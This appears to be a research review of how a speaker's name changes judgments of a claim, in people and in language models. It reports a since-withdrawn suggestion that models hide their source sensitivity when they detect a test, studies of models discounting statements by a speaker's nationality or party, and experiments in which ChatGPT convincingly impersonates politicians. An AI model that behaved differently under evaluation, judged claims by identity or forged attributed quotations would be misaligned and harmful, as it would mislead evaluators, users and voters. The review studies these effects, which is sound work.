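| Participants | Conversation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from both parties | Ten minutes on the environment | The same people beforehand | Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100 |
| 679 Democrats | Ten minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs, or a video game | Warmth of 29.2, against 17.0 and 17.1 |
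| 1,069 from both parties | Five minutes on immigration | A chat about cats and dogs | 67% then chose to talk to a real opponent, against 61% |
| 1,104 Democrats | Five minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs | Warmth 9.75 points higher straight afterwards, 1.0 higher a week later |

The margin of error for the effect after a week runs from −0.4 to 2.5 points. Combining this follow-up with one from the video-game experiment gave a small remaining effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The estimate was larger among the more extreme half of partisans (0.26), but the planned test of whether extremity mattered was not significant (p = .11). Extremity also had no detectable effect on whether people chose to talk to a real opponent.

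Information seems to explain much of the warming. Before the conversation, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but in fact the average Republican moderately supported them. The chatbots were inaccurate too. On a five-point scale of environmental concern, the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. But Democrats' guesses were even lower, so talking to the chatbot moved them closer to the truth. A chatbot this extreme could mislead people who already had a more accurate view of the other side.

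The Republican chatbot raised Democrats' warmth by about 10 to 12 points, while Kim and colleagues' disagreeing opponent raised warmth by only 2.28. The studies used different comparison groups, one a chat about pets and the other a chat with a political ally. Lira Luttges and colleagues also asked people to find out what the other side thought, not to discuss their own opinions. Neither team tested whether changing the speaker's party affected agreement with the same statement, so both sets of results concern feelings about parties more than agreement with claims.

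### Writing like a partisan

AI can also write in a party's voice without naming the party. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested this with GPT-4. The paper came out in July 2025, but a preprint dates from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

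The researchers had GPT-4 write persuasive messages as a Democrat, as a Republican, and with no role. The messages written in a partisan role used that party's language and values but didn't mention the party. Political consultants also wrote messages. Each of 4,955 Americans read one message on each of three issues: vaccine mandates, whether American elections are rigged, and deporting immigrants. Some messages argued for a position and others against it.

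Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those in the voice of the other party. Own-party messages were 1.71 points out of 100 more persuasive when they argued for a position (p = .11) and 0.58 points more persuasive when they argued against one (p = .60). Compared with messages in no particular voice, own-party messages were 1.23 points more persuasive when arguing for a position and 1.28 points less persuasive when arguing against one, but neither difference was significant.

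There were two exceptions, both involving positions more common on the American right. Matching the reader's party raised agreement with the claim that elections are rigged by 4.26 points and with the case against vaccine mandates by 3.69 points. Both effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Readers correctly identified the role-playing model's party only 46% of the time, so this experiment tested style more than identity. Readers who don't recognize that a message comes from their own side have no reason to treat it as an ally's, so the weak results are compatible with the strong effects of explicit names and party endorsements in earlier sections.

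Researchers have since tested chatbots that openly argue for a candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign.

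That experiment shows that an AI can persuade people while openly working for the other side, but not how much more persuasive the same arguments would have been from an apparent ally. Kim and colleagues come closer to that comparison because they told people the chatbot's party. They found no detectable change in opinions, but the conversations were short and covered issues on which people had already taken a position. Longer conversations on less familiar issues might give a different result.

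### When voters know a campaign uses AI

A campaign can also use AI openly, for example to draft a candidate's statements or answer voters' questions. The outreach study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch left open whether people are more forgiving when their own side uses AI.

Seulki Lee-Geiller, a researcher at the University at Albany, studied how voters view the use of AI in campaigns. The university's *Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (2026) reports that people's views of election fairness and trust depend on which party they believe is using AI. The full title of Lee-Geiller's earlier working paper, *AI Use in Election Campaigns Alters Voter Perceptions of Electoral Integrity* (2024), attributes such changes to partisan bias.

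Lee-Geiller's result is about the fairness of elections, not agreement with a message. Someone could think it unfair for the other party to use AI and still find that party's message convincing. Similarly, the British readers of the universal basic income article trusted it less when it had an AI label but supported the policy about as much.

A politician who approves a statement drafted by AI stands behind its words, so in that sense the name on it is accurate. Readers can learn as much about the politician's position from the name as they could if an aide had written the statement. An AI notice might still change what readers think of the politician's effort or sincerity, but the experiments described so far did not combine a named politician with an AI notice on the same text.

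### Words that a public figure never said

Text that AI writes in a politician's name without their approval is falsely attributed. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested how believable such text is. The results below come from the 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*.

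The researchers took questions and answers from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which an audience questions a panel. Half of the speakers were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. ChatGPT answered the same questions in the role of each speaker. A representative sample of 948 Britons then used five-point scales to rate how authentic, coherent and relevant the answers were, without knowing that AI had written some of them.

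When people saw a single answer under the speaker's name, they rated ChatGPT's answers 0.66 standard deviations more authentic than the real ones. Under the overlap formula used earlier to compare politicians' names, the two sets of ratings would overlap by about 74%. The advantage shrank to 0.22 when people saw both answers side by side, and to 0.28 when they also saw the speaker's biography. ChatGPT's lead was much larger for coherence (1.25) and relevance (1.23), partly because the real speakers had to answer on live television, while ChatGPT's answers were tidy prose.

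To test whether readers would believe any answer that came with a name, the researchers put real answers under the names of randomly chosen speakers. Readers rated these 0.46 standard deviations less authentic than real answers under the correct name and 0.71 less authentic than ChatGPT's imitations. So readers did use what they knew about the speakers, and ChatGPT's answers fitted that knowledge well enough to seem authentic.

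Readers judged about half of the AI imitations to differ in content from the speaker's real answer and only about a third to be similar. Similarity had little relation to how authentic an answer seemed. Someone could therefore use AI to give a politician a position that the politician had not expressed, although a different answer did not necessarily take the opposite position.

The imitations also hardly ever used phrases such as "I think" and had a wider vocabulary than the real answers, but readers didn't seem to mind. A language model distinguished real answers from imitations with 89% accuracy. Among people who knew the speakers well, the difference in authenticity ratings was no longer significant. This is probably because there were fewer of them, as their ratings looked almost the same as those in the full sample.

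### How a false name could win agreement

Herbold and colleagues asked whether readers believed the attribution, not whether they agreed with the answers. The argument that a false name would change agreement with AI-written text therefore has to combine their result with experiments on human speakers:

1. Readers see the words and the name, not how someone produced the text. If nothing reveals that AI wrote a sentence, it looks like any other quotation.
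2. A name can change agreement with a sentence even when the attribution is false. In Hanel and colleagues' study of American politicians, false names divided readers about as much as true ones.
3. The name should have this effect only as far as readers believe it. People who doubted that Jeremy Corbyn had made a statement reacted less to his name in one set of statements, though not in the other.
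4. Readers often believe AI-written answers under a public figure's name, as the *Question Time* experiment showed.

Only the last step is based on AI-written text. The second and third are based on text that people wrote, and the first is an assumption that fails whenever a label, a fact-check or an odd style reveals that an AI wrote the text.

Bayes' rule shows why belief in the attribution matters so much. Anna, the reader from the earlier example, expects the mayor to back 80% of true claims about transport and 20% of false ones. Suppose she reads online that the mayor supports the bus lane and thinks there is a probability *q* that the quotation comes from the mayor. Otherwise it comes from a forger, who has a 50% chance of inventing it whether the claim is true or false. The ratio by which she should multiply her odds is then

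[0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)] / [0.2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)]

| Anna's belief that the quotation is genuine (*q*) | Ratio | Her confidence in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 50% |

If the quotation is forged and Anna fully believes it, her confidence in the bus lane rises by 30 percentage points because of something the mayor never said, even though her reasoning is sound. The same forgery would make Ben, who distrusts the mayor, less confident in the bus lane. Someone who wants to turn the mayor's opponents against a policy could therefore invent the mayor's support for it.

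However, disbelief may not protect the politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realized the videos were fake. This finding concerns what people thought of the politician, not whether they agreed with the words.

Doubt also weakens the effect of genuine quotations. If Anna thinks half of what she reads under the mayor's name is fake, a real endorsement raises her confidence to 65% instead of 80%. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a Scripps News poll in which many Americans also said that such adverts had confused them. People can report only the fakes they later discovered or suspected, so the poll can't show how many they believed.

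In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) analysed surveys of 1,003 and 1,059 Americans conducted during and after the 2024 presidential election. In both, people who said they more often saw campaign material they suspected was AI-made had less confidence in the election results. The surveys can't show which came first, since people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that material is AI-made.

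## Do language models also judge a claim by who is said to have made it?

Language models change their rating of a text when only its stated source changes, in a few cases from near-total agreement to none. How much the rating changes depends on the model and the topic, and apparently on whether the text fits what the source would normally say. Models playing the part of voters also respond to party leaders' names, but nobody has yet tested real voters on the same texts.

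### How a name gets into a verdict

Social media platforms have moved away from human fact-checkers, partly because of political pressure in the United States, and He and colleagues note that people now use chatbots to check claims instead. A claim often reaches the model with a name attached. The fact-checking prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gave a "statement originator" with every claim and asked for a label on a scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Readers see only the label, so they can't tell if the name has changed it, and He and colleagues found that people move towards a chatbot's verdict even when it is wrong.

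The speaker's name can then count twice. Ben, from the earlier example, distrusts the mayor, so the mayor's support for the bus lane lowers his confidence in it from 50% to 40%. Suppose he asks a chatbot that has also marked the claim down by the same amount because the mayor made it. If he treats its verdict as separate evidence, his odds fall to 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 and his confidence to 31%.

### A person from China

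Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models that newer ones have since overtaken: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Deepseek Reasoner from China and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. Every model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. The prompt either named no source or attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. The 192,000 ratings were independent of each other, so the same model could rate the same text with and without a named source.

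When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% no matter which model wrote the statements or which model rated them. With agreement already that high, naming a source could lower it a lot but raise it only a little.

Naming "a person from China" as the speaker lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for Deepseek Reasoner, the Chinese model, at 6.2 points out of 100 across all topics. The table shows the larger drop on international politics.

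| Model | Change with "a person from China", compared with no source |
|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

The best-known case is a statement by Grok 2 in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. Deepseek Reasoner gave it 85% agreement when the prompt credited it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt credited it to "a person from China". The explanation given with the 0% was that a Chinese person should be expected to uphold the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The 85% is sometimes wrongly described as the score with no source. In a similar case, Deepseek Reasoner gave a pro-independence statement 50% with no source and 0% when the prompt named Deepseek Reasoner itself as the author.

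Germani and Spitale picked these cases to show the models' reasoning, so the averages are a better guide to the usual size of the effect. On average, the effect was strong on Taiwan, Ukraine and media freedom but absent on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements under a Chinese person's name (+1.2 points) and slightly less under an American's (−1.5). Describing the author as a language model changed agreement by less than one point.

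### The speaker or the mismatch?

Germani and Spitale favour the explanation that models mark down only statements that don't fit the views they attribute to Chinese people, rather than anything a Chinese person says. They argue that the models treat people as holding their government's views and judge statements from that assumed viewpoint. Their best evidence is that Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded health care 95% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it didn't fit the American system.

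It is unclear where the habit comes from. The models may have learned it from ordinary text, or from the later training that shapes how they respond to users. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports that one openly documented recipe for this later training changed whose claims fact-checking models accept.

Loi builds on this reading and argues that the models respond to how well the source fits the position. Testing this requires pairing at least two sources with each of at least two texts that take different positions. If the models mark down a source whatever the text, its name should lower agreement by about the same amount on both texts. If they respond to fit, the gap between the sources should change with the text, and may even reverse. This is an interaction like the one in the earlier comparison of party supporters, with the text in place of the reader's party. Germani and Spitale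 varied the source on every text, but they didn't choose the texts to suit one source and clash with another.

Loi first explored the question in 26 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In most of them, the model rated one argument seven times, first without a source and then attributed to different politicians, think tanks and campaign groups. Two of the conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, both about Germany's debt brake, come close to the design described above. The debt brake is a constitutional limit on government borrowing that the right tends to defend and the left tends to criticise. Claude rated the argument's strength from 0 to 1.

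| Stated source | Keep the debt brake | Reform the debt brake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Christian Lindner (free-market FDP) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Saskia Esken (centre-left SPD) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| German Economic Institute (close to business) | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Friedrich Ebert Foundation (close to the SPD) | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The left-leaning sources lost points for defending the debt brake, and the model's written reason was that the position didn't fit them. But Lindner gained points for an equally unexpected position, and the model's reason was that economic constraints must be severe if they had changed his mind. The two left-leaning sources also scored below their right-leaning counterparts on both texts, so a preference for right-leaning sources would explain these scores at least as well as a mismatch between source and position does.

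The audit can't settle the question, because the model gave its ratings one after another in the same conversation and could see its earlier ones. In eight conversations, all seven ratings were identical. Loi at first took this as a sign that models hide their sensitivity to sources when they detect a test, but withdrew that claim in October 2026, along with the claim that left-leaning sources receive a larger penalty.

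Loi's later study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, is the stronger test. Loi registered the plan in advance and collected 2,976 usable ratings from newer systems. In one comparison, the model rated two arguments under the names of CODEPINK, an American anti-war organisation, and the College Republicans, a student group.

| Stated source | National-security argument | Other argument |
|---|---|---|
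| CODEPINK | 0.359 | 0.742 |
| College Republicans | 0.639 | 0.721 |
| Gap | −0.280 | +0.021 |

The first argument was rated 0.28 points lower under CODEPINK's name than under the Republicans' name, while the second was rated no lower. A general dislike of CODEPINK can't explain that difference. A mismatch between the argument and the source's political side can, but so could other explanations, such as a view that an anti-war group knows little about national security. The study had no anonymous version, so it can't show which of the two names changed the first rating. An equal penalty for every departure from a source's political side didn't fit all the results, and Loi doesn't claim to have isolated the mechanism.

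Marking an argument down because it doesn't fit its stated speaker is hard to justify. By Bayes' rule, a speaker who argues against their expected position should usually be more convincing, as with the strict president who calls for protecting immigrants. If the model doubts that the speaker really made the argument, it should ignore the name, which would return the rating to its level without a source but not push it lower. A lower rating would be justified only if the speaker's support counts against the claim, as the mayor's does for Ben. In the written evaluations that Loi examined, doubts about who made the argument were mixed with judgements of how strong it was.

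Loi still thinks models should take sources into account, but wants them to separately assess the argument, the source's reliability and the likelihood that the attribution is true, and to show how each affects the answer.

### Three leaders and 791 simulated voters

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, ran a fuller version of the crossed design before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. They took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of the three main parties, Pedro Sánchez (PSOE, centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (PP, centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (VOX, radical right). They removed the leaders' and parties' names from the posts, then presented every post under each leader's name and with no name.

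The readers were 791 personas, each an AI-written profile of an imaginary person with a biography and a set of moral or cultural values. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b played all of them. Each post went to 300 personas, who supported it (+1), rejected it (−1) or stayed neutral (0). The profiles didn't include political leanings, so the researchers asked each persona separately to place itself on a ten-point left-right scale.

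The table shows how much each leader's name changed support for the same post.

| Personas | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |
| All | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.191 |

About two-thirds of the answers didn't change. Sánchez's and Feijóo's names had the same average effect, although left personas penalised Sánchez least and right personas penalised Feijóo least. Left personas supported posts about the economy slightly more under Sánchez's name (+0.04). But every group marked down corruption posts under every name, and left personas penalised Sánchez (−0.338) about as heavily as Feijóo (−0.329).

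Some of this penalty may again come from a mismatch between the post and the name attached to it. A post that speaks for the government makes sense only from Sánchez, the prime minister, and a keyword check found that 46% of the posts were implausible under at least one of the names. The average penalty was 0.07 to 0.09 under the true author's name and 0.15 to 0.23 under an implausible name. These categories contain different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

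### Why simulated voters need a check

Yeste and colleagues compared their personas with 48 monthly surveys by CIS, Spain's public polling institute, in which people rated the three leaders. Left, centre and right personas ranked the leaders in the same order as the corresponding groups of Spaniards did over the whole period. But there are only six ways to rank three leaders, and a model trained on enough text to place each party roughly would largely reproduce these rankings. The surveys also measured opinions of the leaders, not of these posts, so they can't show whether the leaders' names affect the personas as much as they would affect people.

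The match is also out of date. Among right-wing Spaniards, the order agreed with the personas' in every survey up to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 since then, as opinion on the right moved towards Abascal. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, before this shift, so a campaign that tested its posts on these personas in the autumn of 2026 would have been testing them on an outdated picture of the electorate.

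The study's roughly 1.3 million judgements all come from one model, so its narrow margins of error measure how consistently that model reacts, not how real voters would react. The personas also cluster in the middle of the scale: among those built on cultural values, 41% placed themselves at exactly 5, compared with 22% of survey respondents. The most important check would be to show Spanish voters the same posts under the same names.

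### How models compare with people

The closest human comparison is Hanel and colleagues' American study of politicians' quotations. The table gives the effect of naming a speaker, compared with naming none, as a share of the scale.

| Readers | Name from their own side | Name from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Americans one unit from average | +3% to +14% | −9% to −15% |
| Left personas | −2% (Sánchez) | −6% (Feijóo), −14% (Abascal) |
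| Right personas | −2% (Feijóo), −4% (Abascal) | −6% (Sánchez) |

People and personas both respond more negatively to a statement when it is attributed to an opponent. People also responded more favorably to quotations attributed to their own side, but the personas on average did not. This may be because the Americans rated bland quotations chosen to hide the speaker's party, while the personas judged partisan posts, many of them about corruption.

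Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had models label how positive statements were and compared the results with a 2018 experiment on human coders. Party names changed the human coders' labels only when the party was at one of Austria's ideological extremes, the Greens or the far-right FPÖ. The models also reacted to the two mainstream parties, labelling the same statements as more positive when they were attributed to the Greens or the centre-left, and more negative when they were attributed to the centre-right or the far right. The labels measure perceived tone rather than agreement, but the models and people were doing the same kind of task.

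People and models may also react differently when a speaker argues out of character. Trump and Obama influenced their own supporters most when they did this, whereas the models in Loi's most prominent cases rated such arguments lower. However, the speech experiment measured changes in listeners' views on immigration, while Loi measured ratings of an argument's strength.

Supporters' and opponents' reactions to a name can cancel out across a population, but if a name lowers a widely used fact-checking model's rating of a claim, readers of every party get the lower rating. Yeste and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues that changed only the name in the text, across 1.9 billion data points, and found that models penalise right-wing politicians and favour left-wing ones.
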